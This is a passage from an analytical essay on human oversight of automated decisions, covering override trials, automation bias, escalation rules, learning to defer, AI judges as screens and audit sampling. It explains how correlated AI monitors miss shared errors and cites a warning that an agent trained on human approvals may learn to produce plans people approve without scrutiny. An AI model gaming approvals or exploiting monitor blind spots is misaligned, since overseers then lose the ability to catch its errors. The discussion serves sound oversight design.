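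A company cannot tell from an override alone whether it reflects knowledge or habit. In the field experiment behind *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. The researchers suspected behavioural biases. Yet the supermarket managers also changed the timing of their orders, apparently for good reasons. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) reports that workers in a vending-machine business who adopted an algorithm for choosing products used it mainly on machines with volatile sales and avoided using it on the busiest ones. They may have known those machines well, or they may have been reluctant to experiment where a mistake would be most visible.

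### Amazon's argument for enforcement

Overrides also make the software harder to judge. In July 2026, Business Insider reported on software that Amazon was testing to decide where warehouse staff should work. According to an internal document quoted in HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without control over its use. If the software assigns eight people to a line, but the manager keeps twelve and every parcel leaves on time, the company doesn't learn whether eight would have been enough. Amazon therefore planned to enforce the software's decisions more strictly, according to the documents.

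The managers also complained that the software moved people away after a brief dip in parcel volume, although the work might return minutes later. One asked whether it took into account that Henry, who is 1.90 metres tall and weighs 113 kilos, was much better at chasing parcels than the small, 67-year-old Henrietta. This may be information the system lacks, but it may also be prejudice about age and sex, which an experienced manager could easily mistake for knowledge of her staff.

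BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers also distrusted recommendations that seemed to leave their own area short of people. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), the documents also describe managers overstaffing and hiding the hours by editing time records. Editing the records does more damage than an open override because it corrupts the data needed to settle the disagreement over staffing. Amazon disputed the report's premise, saying that it was testing the tools in only a few American warehouses and that managers still made the final staffing decisions.

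Amazon is right that overrides interfere with measurement, but it could solve the problem without abolishing them. Like the car-parts retailer, it could follow the managers in a random selection of cases and the software in the others. Enforcing the software's decisions in every case also causes problems while the software is still learning. BloombergQuint reports that in 2019 executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on a staffing program called AutoFlow and mostly refrain from intervening. The manager then in charge of shipping there recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it". At first, the program overreacted to modest shifts.

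### Accepting large errors

Automation bias, or checking too little, is the opposite failure. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment that Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran in 2021 with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich. The students predicted from short profiles how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from human participants, and the researchers had matched the two sources so that their advice was almost identical. Some students had to accept the advice unchanged, while others could adjust it.

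The students adjusted the advice less often when it came from the model, and their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. A company would most want a reviewer to step in when a recommendation has a large error. Yet whatever the source of the advice, the students were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than ones with small errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes.

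Perhaps the students missed the large errors because they relied on much the same information as the model. Suppose a boy with poor grades and no plans for university scores near the top in the test. The model's estimate is far too low because his profile is misleading, and it also misleads the student judging the estimate. The car-parts buyers had information from outside the software, which may be why they could correct it. The experiment also provides little evidence about absurd errors, such as an order for 40,000 umbrellas instead of 40, which a planner would probably stop.

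Students guessing strangers' marks are a poor stand-in for professionals, and the loss of accuracy specifically after advice from the model was not statistically significant. But another result matters for policy. Students found the model more attractive when they could adjust the advice, even though their adjustments reduced accuracy. When they had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model over people 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by seven percentage points. Students who could adjust the advice were also more confident in their predictions.

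### Green's argument

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green thinks the governments behind these policies wrongly assume that a person can judge an algorithm's output well enough to protect the public from its errors.

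Green's first premise is that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them. Police in London thought a face-recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Explaining the output didn't solve the problem in the experiments he cites, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green also points out that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes.

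The next premise is that a safeguard can lead people to accept a bad system even if the safeguard doesn't work. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, partly because they were free to disregard it. If judges use that freedom badly, it offers little reassurance. Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people using the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. But the investigators had not chosen the system, and the chief put its error rate at 96%.

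Green concludes that institutions should have to justify a system before they use it. An agency would publish a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision, that it has passed rigorous tests, and that any proposed human oversight works in practice. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green would ban some uses. In other cases, the algorithm would have a smaller role when the decision needed more individual judgement or the algorithm was less reliable.

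This conclusion also assumes that institutions would examine their own systems better than employees examine single decisions. An agency that wants to buy a system can write a flattering report about it, and Green concedes that getting the public properly involved remains an open challenge. His proposal does have a major practical advantage for companies that automate at high volume, because the work of justifying a system doesn't grow with the number of decisions. Even a platform making five million decisions a day could do that work thoroughly.

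Green wants officials to presume that oversight is ineffective until someone shows otherwise, and the retailer did show otherwise for one kind of product, new car parts. That result doesn't refute him, because he doesn't claim that people never improve on algorithms. Without the trial, the retailer could have wrongly concluded either that its buyers were good at overriding the software or that they were useless at it.

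The same result, however, counts against his recommendation that developers test human oversight in a laboratory, first on laypeople and then on practitioners, before anyone uses the algorithm for real decisions. Such tests would reveal automation bias, but they could miss the main benefit of an experienced buyer, who can't phone a friend at a parts manufacturer from a laboratory. Companies therefore also need trials in real stores and depots.

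Green writes about governments, though he notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A car-parts retailer that misjudges its buyers loses money, so it has a reason to find out. A city council may never notice that it has misjudged its caseworkers, because the losses fall on people who apply for benefits. Delivery platforms are in the retailer's position when they decide what to stock, but when they wrongly suspend someone, the loss falls mainly on that person. No elected body approves the platforms' software in advance, although the Platform Work Directive gives workers' representatives a part in later evaluations.

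### Can better design rescue the overseer?

Some researchers think the overseer's job itself can be improved. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas and Kerstan explored this with four groups of psychologists and computer scientists. Participants had twenty minutes to check the marks a language model had given to 82 answers, or less than fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the model's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases.

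Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work. She needs power, knowledge, the motivation to do the job properly, and control over her own conduct, which tiredness can undermine. The field studies fit these conditions fairly well. The car-parts buyers had knowledge about new products but less to contribute on old ones. The managers who gave in to independent store owners had power and perhaps knowledge, but their aim had changed. The workshops produced opinions and paper prototypes of better screens, so they don't show that people would catch more errors using those screens.

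*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) extends human oversight beyond reviewing single decisions. In its framework, some people correct single outputs as they appear, others watch for patterns over many decisions and repair the system, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. On a delivery platform, a shift manager might restore one courier's account while an engineer notices that the face-matching software fails in bad light. This answers part of Green's criticism, because his definition of human oversight covers only judgement about a specific decision.

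Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, rather than by the number of reviewers. Green would presumably welcome this standard but point out that their framework is a proposal that someone still has to test. He also argues that if a use of software is unjust in itself, overseers who remove its errors only make it easier to defend, a problem that no redesign can solve.

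### Losses that don't reduce profit

Most of the field evidence on overrides concerns revenue, profit or working time. Profit is a reasonable measure for decisions about stocking car parts, because the company loses money when a shelf is empty or a brake pad goes unsold, but it is a bad measure for decisions about workers and sellers, who bear much of the harm from mistakes.

On the example platform, which makes 300 suspensions a day, reviewers clear nine innocent couriers and three guilty ones daily. Suppose that keeping an innocent courier saves the platform $50 in recruitment and keeping a guilty one costs it $400 in further fraud. Including the reviewers' $4,000 in wages, overrides cost the platform $4,750 a day, while the nine innocent couriers keep $9,000 between them. A trial that measured only profit would show that overrides lose money, and the company might abolish them even though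 they do more good than harm overall.

Productivity figures have the same weakness. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* describes a fifteen-day experiment in which researchers compared how Alibaba warehouse workers responded to work assigned by an algorithm and by a person. UCLA Anderson Review reports that productivity rose by an average of 17.9% when workers believed an algorithm had set their workload. But workers who think an assignment is fair may work harder even if it isn't, so their higher output isn't evidence that the algorithm treats them fairly.

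Measuring the couriers' lost earnings would be better, but the retailer's method would then be hard to copy. A shop that ignores its buyers' overrides at random loses some sales, whereas a platform that ignored its reviewers' overrides at random would suspend couriers whom its own staff had just cleared. The Platform Work Directive's rule on human decisions would presumably forbid that. A platform could instead randomly vary how much time and information its reviewers get, and compare how many innocent couriers each group lets the software suspend.

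The harm that wrong decisions do to sellers may not appear in a marketplace's accounts at all. If a marketplace wrongly removes a small shop's listing for a child seat, the customer may buy one from another seller on the same site. The shop loses the sale, but the marketplace collects about the same commission, so the error doesn't show up in its profit figures.

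## Choosing which decisions a person sees

A platform that makes five million decisions a day can have people check only a small share of them. Companies usually select that share by escalation, which means passing a decision to a person if it meets a stated condition, such as a refund above $200 or a poor match between a courier's selfie and the photograph on file. Every other decision takes effect without review, so the conditions determine which errors a person has a chance to correct.

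### Common triggers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines three common conditions in one rule. An agent should stop and ask if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set limit. A platform can add conditions for unfamiliar cases and for decisions that affect someone's income, but each condition misses some decisions that a person should see.

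A spending limit is easy to write and enforce, but it applies to one decision at a time. A courier can lose thirty cents on every trip, and an agent can place forty orders of $190 under a $200 limit, without triggering it.

Irreversibility is a poor guide to importance. A rule that sends irreversible decisions to a person would flag every dispatch, although most dispatches matter too little and are too urgent to review. It could also miss suspensions, because a programmer might reasonably label them reversible. A rule based on a decision's effect on income would catch suspensions, but it would miss the gradual loss when software offers a courier slightly fewer jobs each week, because no single reduction matters much.

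Some evidence supports sending novel cases to a person, since the car-parts buyers improved on the software for new parts but did worse than it on old ones. But a case can look familiar even when conditions have changed. If a bridge closed yesterday, a route across it still resembles thousands of successful trips. A trigger based on the software's uncertainty may miss the problem for the same reason.

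### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth its cost *c* when *p* × *L* × *r*, the loss it prevents on average, is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *r* is the chance that the reviewer corrects the error.

A bad route may make a parcel late. If lateness costs $3, 0.2% of routes are wrong and a reviewer corrects 70% of the errors she sees, checking a route saves about 0.4 cents on average. If the check takes two minutes and her time costs $40 an hour, it costs $1.33. Even if the route had a 50% chance of being wrong, the check would save only $1.05 on average.

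Reviewing suspended accounts, by contrast, is worthwhile. Ten of the example platform's 300 daily suspensions are wrong, and each wrong one costs the courier $1,000. With the same 70% correction rate, a review saves $23.33 on average, and the twenty minutes it takes cost $13.33. The rule ignores the harm a reviewer can do by reversing correct decisions. If she clears 1% of guilty couriers and each causes $400 in further fraud losses, the saving falls by about $3.90 but still exceeds the cost of the review.

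A platform that counted only its own $50 saving on each innocent courier would value the review at $1.17 and skip it. Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on *r*, which companies may overestimate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If *r* were 30%, reviewing a suspension would save $10 and no longer cover its cost. Giving reviewers better information might then be wiser than dropping the review, which the Platform Work Directive would not allow anyway.

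Errors can also feed into later decisions. Darapaneni and colleagues model this with the average cost per action

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*),

where *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* is the expected harm from one such action and *β* describes how much the harm grows as more actions go unreviewed. If *β* is zero, the company should review everything when *h* exceeds *c* and nothing otherwise. With the propagation they assume, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when *h* is about a third of *c*, but only 8% when *h* is four-fifths of *c*. A retailer would have to estimate *β* from its own records. It probably matters more for stock orders, where one mistake distorts the next order, than for late parcels.

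### Screening five million decisions

The example platform could check its five million decisions with a screen, software that flags suspicious decisions for a person to review. Suppose the screen catches 90% of the 10,000 errors and wrongly flags 1% of the 4,990,000 correct decisions. It produces 9,000 true flags and 49,900 false ones, so only about 15% of the flags are real errors. Checking the flags at two minutes each would take about 245 reviewers a day, compared with 20,800 for checking every decision. If the reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see, they fix 6,300 of the 10,000. They miss another 2,700, and the remaining 1,000 are never flagged for review.

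A vendor could honestly report far higher precision for the same screen by testing it on a set where half the decisions are wrong, since 99% of its flags would then be real errors. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI workflows, points out that the proportion of errors in such a test doesn't estimate their frequency in ordinary work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises companies to choose a threshold and then use the actual volume of decisions and frequency of errors to convert its error rates into an expected number of cases for reviewers.

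A large company can afford the 245 reviewers, but most of their work fails the expected-loss rule. They cost about $78,500 a day. The day's errors cost $39,970, and correcting 63% of them saves about $25,200, assuming the screen and the reviewers do equally well on cheap and expensive errors. The platform would do better to send reviewers every suspension and very few late parcels.

Flags on small errors can still be useful if they are grouped. If 3,000 flags concern routes over the same closed bridge, one person can spend an hour dealing with the closure and prevent $9,000 of losses. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) cites a similar method that helps people supervise software agents by condensing thousands of activity records into fourteen types of failure.

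### Longer queues and weaker attention

A manager could lower the threshold for a flag to catch some of the 1,000 errors that never reach a reviewer. In the table, the lower threshold catches 97% of errors but wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 9,000 | 9,700 |
| False flags | 49,900 | 249,500 |
| Share of flags that are real | 15% | 3.7% |
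| Reviewers needed at two minutes a flag | 245 | 1,080 |
| Errors fixed if reviewers correct 70% | 6,300 | 6,790 |

The platform would need 835 more reviewers to fix 490 more errors. If it kept only the original 245 reviewers, they would have 27 seconds for each flag. If hurry or boredom reduced the correction rate below 65%, reviewers would fix fewer errors with the longer queue than with the shorter one.

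Such a fall is plausible because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, although they knew the proportion in advance. Taking the majority view of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because a majority is even more likely to be wrong when each person is more likely to be wrong than right.

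The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. Of the unlabelled cells, 20% were cancerous. The app mixed in cells with known answers and told users whether they had got those right. When half of the known cells were cancerous instead of 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled ones but raised more false alarms. The researchers also reduced misses without changing the mix, by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, averaging nine people's estimates and using the known cells to correct the tendency to guess too low. Misses fell to about 9%, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes.

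A platform could copy the feedback by mixing known errors into its reviewers' queue, but it would have to test whether this helps, because judging a courier's explanation is quite different from sorting cells. Copying the nine opinions would be harder to justify. Nine twenty-minute reviews of a suspension cost $120, while even perfect review saves only about $33 on average.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a flag show the evidence, the available options and the reason the software couldn't decide. Where a shallow check could do real damage, it recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that people who can only let a process continue or stop it may be especially prone to fatigue and automation bias. A dispatcher who sees three possible routes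 has more to think about than one who sees a single route and an "approve" button.

### Learning when to defer

A threshold on the software's confidence ignores whether a person would do better. The software might be only 60% sure about both a blurred selfie and next month's demand for an old brake pad. A reviewer would almost certainly judge the selfie correctly, but an experienced buyer would predict the demand less accurately than the software. Methods known as learning to defer use past cases to estimate how likely the software and the person each are to be right, then give the decision to whichever is more likely to be.

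This approach can overload the best reviewer, because the software sends her every case she judges better than anyone else. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) limit each person's workload and assign different costs to different errors. One model estimates whether a transaction is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. An optimiser then distributes the whole batch of transactions. In tests with simulated teams of nine fraud analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives.

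Alves and colleagues also argue against training the decision software and the deferral rule together. Joint training can leave the software poor at deciding the cases that people usually handle. If the reviewers are absent one night, the software has to decide those cases itself.

Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the usual load was 50. The paper's method counts how many cases a person has handled and learns when to stop sending more. It beat existing methods in tests, but the tests used simulated experts whose fatigue followed a curve the researchers had chosen. Reviewers on the example platform would see 240 flags per shift, though these are simpler than medical scans.

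A review queue delays decisions as well as tiring reviewers. The platform's 245 reviewers clear about 7,350 flags an hour and have no spare capacity. If a rainstorm doubles the number of flags for two hours, 14,700 cases build up, and a new case waits two hours. By then the food is cold, and a courier whose suspension is awaiting human review may have made several more fraudulent deliveries.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a threshold that changes with the queue. The software sends a post to a person only if the expected harm from leaving the decision to the software exceeds the estimated harm from delaying other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts waiting. In a rainstorm, the example platform would therefore stop escalating doubtful routes but continue to escalate serious suspensions. The method did better than fixed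 thresholds in simulations, though the model assumes reviewers always discover the truth.

Social networks have faced this problem for years. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook used queueing theory and simulation to run its review system. Lykouris and Weng cite company figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer.

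### Confident errors

Learning to defer still needs a good estimate of when the software is wrong. Software that plans a route with an outdated map may be 99% confident, because nothing in its data shows that a bridge on the route has closed. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between handover, where a person takes over at the limits of the system's competence, and error detection, where a person notices that the system has made a mistake. A confidence threshold is designed for handover, and it can detect errors only to the extent that the software is less confident when it is wrong.

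Language models vary greatly in when they pass a decision to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in each type of case, then estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass on half its decisions. This was about 53%, little better than chance, for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for the same company's GPT-5-nano. Neither size nor design explained the differences between models.

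When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models' behaviour implied overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and actual accuracy of 78%. But it was far too cautious about some loan applications and far too confident about some potentially toxic comments, which a company that checked only the average would have missed.

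If the person is always right, the model should escalate a decision whenever its own chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 75% when an error (*L*) costs four times as much as a review (*c*). Training on worked examples of this calculation helped a great deal, and one model then made the right choice in practically every test. Without the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84%. Training can therefore teach a model to apply the expected-loss rule, but the company still has to find out how often the model is wrong.

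Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second gave better signs of which answers were wrong.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) focuses mainly on "missed support", where an agent acts alone although help would have improved the result. It proposes that agents ask for help as rarely as possible while keeping such misses below a set limit. A company can't measure these misses by checking only the cases where the agent asked for help, so it also has to check some of the others, for example through random sampling. Checking unflagged cases can also correct errors. In a simulation of American food-benefit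 payments, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared reviewing only AI-flagged cases with combining AI flags and ordinary review. When the AI system caught only some of the detectable errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that met the target fell from 21 to 17 with flags alone, but only from 27 to 25 with the combination.

### A second AI model as the screen

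Another AI model can do the screening. If each check cost a tenth of a cent, screening five million decisions a day would cost $5,000 daily, whereas two-minute human reviews would cost nearly $6.7 million. Without a cheap AI check, most small decisions would realistically get no individual check. The model could also read a courier's message or a seller's product description, which a simple numerical rule can't do.

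A second model is less useful as a screen if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Buying a better model from the same supplier might therefore make the screen less independent of the first model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, in line with the standard formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation.

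Adding more models can make the result worse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model outperformed the panel because weaker models with similar errors outvoted it. Disagreement within the panel was also an unreliable sign of a difficult case. A company that sends decisions to a person only when its models disagree would miss the errors all the models share.

Using an expensive model to check a cheap one has the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models designed to return only a verdict. Even with more computation, the language models made nearly all the same confident errors as one of the cheaper models, so passing that model's doubtful cases to the language models brought little improvement.

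On the example platform, a second screen that also caught 90% of errors, independently of the first, would reduce the 1,000 missed errors to 100. If 500 of the 1,000 came from an outdated map that both screens relied on, 550 would remain. A third screen that used the same map wouldn't find those 500 either. Even a very simple program that compared planned and actual travel times might find them.

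AI judges also have trouble noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested them on clinical notes with five kinds of remedy, including different instructions and repeated votes. None made the judges good enough at detecting omissions in single notes. A model that checks a suspension might likewise confirm every statement in the file without noticing that the courier's explanation is missing. The platform could handle that omission with an ordinary rule that blocks the suspension until the file contains a reply or the deadline for one has passed.

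Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors the judges share. A platform needs to base those examples on evidence from outside the models, such as a phone call to the restaurant.

### Scarce attention

Some critics think this kind of automation pushes people out of oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that an agent produces more plans, messages and actions than its user can follow. After many requests for approval, the user stops reading them closely. She also does less of the work herself and gradually loses the skill needed to spot mistakes. If developers then treat her approvals as evidence of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce plans that people approve quickly. This last step is a warning about what could happen, and much of the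 evidence for the earlier steps comes from programmers and people writing with chatbots.

On social networks, software decides which posts look suspicious and which of those a moderator sees. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) argues that human review of this selection can't make up for the problems the software fails to identify. A company with enough people to review every decision faithfully wouldn't need the automation.

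Clyde is right about the 1,000 errors that never reach a reviewer. But his last argument overlooks the option of having 245 people correct 63% of the errors without reviewing everything. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* argues that human judgement is now the scarce resource in software development and that people should review only cases that are contested, have serious consequences or exceed an agent's authority. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limiting what agents may do without approval, running automated checks before human review and grouping related actions. So they agree with much of the case for screening, provided that companies protect the reviewers' ability to judge.

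Reviewers who see only flagged cases can lose their sense of what an ordinary decision looks like. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating tasks and having people regularly work without AI. If each of the platform's reviewers spent one hour of an eight-hour shift on such work, the platform would need 280 people instead of 245 to clear the same queue. A company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop that hour. It could also raise the threshold for flagging cases, which would shorten the queue without any outsider noticing.

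Giving reviewers some control over what they see may make the work more stimulating. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the task repetitive, but a filter that let them choose which conversations to concentrate on made it more stimulating. The study didn't test whether they caught more errors. The tutors also remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference, and they had some reason to doubt it, since the lecturer used it to update the assistant only once. A platform could at least tell a reviewer when her refusal of a suspension has led an engineer to correct the face-matching software.

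## Auditing a sample of decisions inside the company

Escalation catches only the kinds of error that someone anticipated when writing its conditions. The example platform's screen misses 1,000 of the day's 10,000 errors, but a real company would not know that number. To estimate it, the company has to check unflagged decisions. A random sample gives every decision the same chance of selection, so a route over a closed bridge that the software lists as open is as likely to be checked as any other route.

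Complaints can't replace auditing a sample. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, checks a daily sample of what its users see for content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results correlate only weakly with confirmed complaints from users. Some users were looking for such content, so they don't report it.

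The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an American standard for auditors of company accounts, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. Checking 3,000 of five million decisions lets a company estimate the error rate across all of them and find causes by examining a few errors closely, though it directly corrects very few decisions.

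### Defining an error and drawing the sample

The auditor first has to write down what counts as an error. A late meal doesn't prove that the dispatch was wrong, since the courier may have had a puncture. The platform could count a route as wrong if the software had the data to find one at least five minutes faster. But a route over a closed bridge would then count as correct if the map showed the bridge as open. To find outdated maps, the company has to compare routes with the actual roads.

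*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what an organisation must specify before anyone checks a claim: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to decide the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our dispatch software is accurate" does not meet these requirements, but "Fewer than 0.5% of March's dispatches broke version 4 of the routing rules" could, if the records exist. A company that settles the definition after seeing the cases can choose one that excludes the embarrassing ones.

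A program then draws the cases at random from the full list of decisions. Taking the first 3,000 on a Monday morning would be easier, but it would miss problems that occur only at other times, such as Friday nights.

### Judging the cases

The judges should record their own answer before they see what the software decided. For a suspension, they would see the photographs and trip records but not the fraud score. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes such an audit of AI labels on 19,405 research publications. A person judged 1,000 of them without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. The researchers then multiplied one set of the AI's counts by about 0.42, a deliberately cautious correction.

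Two people should judge at least part of the sample independently. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) treats disagreement between auditors as an audit risk, because human review is subjective. When errors are rare, however, simple agreement rates are misleading. If two judges each find six errors in 3,000 cases but never pick the same case, they still agree on 99.6% of cases. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

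*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about zero for these two judges.

False alarms distort the estimate even more. If *θ* is the true error rate, *r* the share of errors that a judge recognises and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly calls errors, the measured rate is

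*m* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

With *r* at 90% and *f* at 1%, the example platform's reviewers would report about 35 errors in a sample of 3,000, but only about five would be real. The platform would estimate its error rate at 1.2% instead of 0.2%. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when the true rate is 0.1%, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate makes roughly half of the reported violations false.

Solving the equation for *θ* gives a correction, (*m* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*), but this requires a very accurate estimate of *f*. If the platform estimated *f* at 0.9% when it was actually 1%, the corrected error rate would be 0.31%. Having a second person judge the 35 reported errors is more practical. At twenty minutes each, that takes less than twelve hours and should remove most of the false ones.

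Pinterest has a language model do most of the judging and sends a random part of the sample to people as a check. It says the model costs less than a tenth as much as human review. The model is separate from the software that removes content, and its labels trigger no action against users. This separation makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Pinterest keeps the actual violation rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

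### What six errors in 3,000 mean

At the platform's error rate of 0.2%, a random sample of 3,000 decisions should contain about six errors. If the judges make no mistakes and find exactly six, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 0.07% to 0.44%, or between 3,700 and 21,800 errors a day. If the true rate were 0.44%, a sample would contain six errors or fewer only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.07%, a sample would contain six or more about as rarely.

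A sample four times as large, with 24 errors, would narrow the interval to about 0.13% to 0.30%. The total number of decisions hardly affects precision as long as the sample is a small part of it. For a platform with 50 million decisions a day, a sample of 3,000 would give the same precision, and at two minutes a case the review would still take 100 hours and cost $4,000. Reviewing every decision would take ten times as many people on the larger platform.

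A sample without any errors doesn't show that the software makes none. If the true error rate were 0.1%, about one in twenty samples of 3,000 decisions would contain no errors. A clean sample therefore only makes rates above 0.1% unlikely, and 0.1% is 5,000 errors a day. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) describes a social network where as few as one item in 100,000 may break a given rule. On many days its sample contains no violations, so the network reports the upper end of the interval estimated for the violation rate.

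The six errors are also worth examining individually, because each represents about 1,700 others that day. If one is a route over the closed bridge, an engineer can search the log for every other route that used it. If the platform instead spreads its 3,000 cases over fifty days and all six errors fall on the same day, the software probably failed badly that day.

### Sampling small groups and large sums

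A random sample can easily miss software errors that mainly affect a small group. Suppose couriers on cargo bikes account for 0.1% of decisions, or 5,000 a day, and 5% of those are wrong. A sample of 3,000 would include about three of the group's decisions and have only a 14% chance of including any of the group's errors. If the auditor draws 100 cases at random from the group, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

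This is the reason for stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. To get the overall rate, she weights each group's error rate by its share of all decisions:

*p* = Σ *W*ₕ*p*ₕ.

If she finds five errors among 100 cargo-bike decisions and six among 2,900 others, the estimated overall error rate is 0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.207%, or about 0.21%. Dividing the eleven errors by 3,000 would give 0.37%, which is too high because cargo-bike decisions make up a much larger share of the sample than of all decisions.

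The auditor needs to sample suspensions separately, because the platform suspends only 300 couriers a day and a random sample of 3,000 from all decisions would usually include none of them. If the auditor checked 300 of a month's 9,000 suspensions and found ten wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 1.6% to 6%.

Part of the sample should stay purely random, because the auditor can only stratify by groups that someone has thought of. If the software fails on one model of phone and nobody has made phone models a stratum, the random cases offer the best chance of discovering the failure.

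Screening software can also define the strata. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes that a classifier sort comments into groups by how likely they are to break the rules, and that people then judge a random sample from each group. A poor classifier makes this less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because the rate in each group comes from the human judgements.

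Sampling flagged decisions more heavily can make the estimate much more accurate. With a purely random sample of 3,000, the platform's estimate of its daily errors would typically be off by about 4,100. If it drew about 700 cases from the decisions that its screen flags and 2,300 from the rest, the typical error would fall to about 1,700. A purely random sample would need almost 18,000 cases to match that accuracy. But the platform would still learn little about how many errors the screen misses. The 2,300 unflagged cases would contain half an error on average, and if reviewers found none, the platform still couldn't rule out as many as 6,400 missed errors a day, when the actual number is 1,000.

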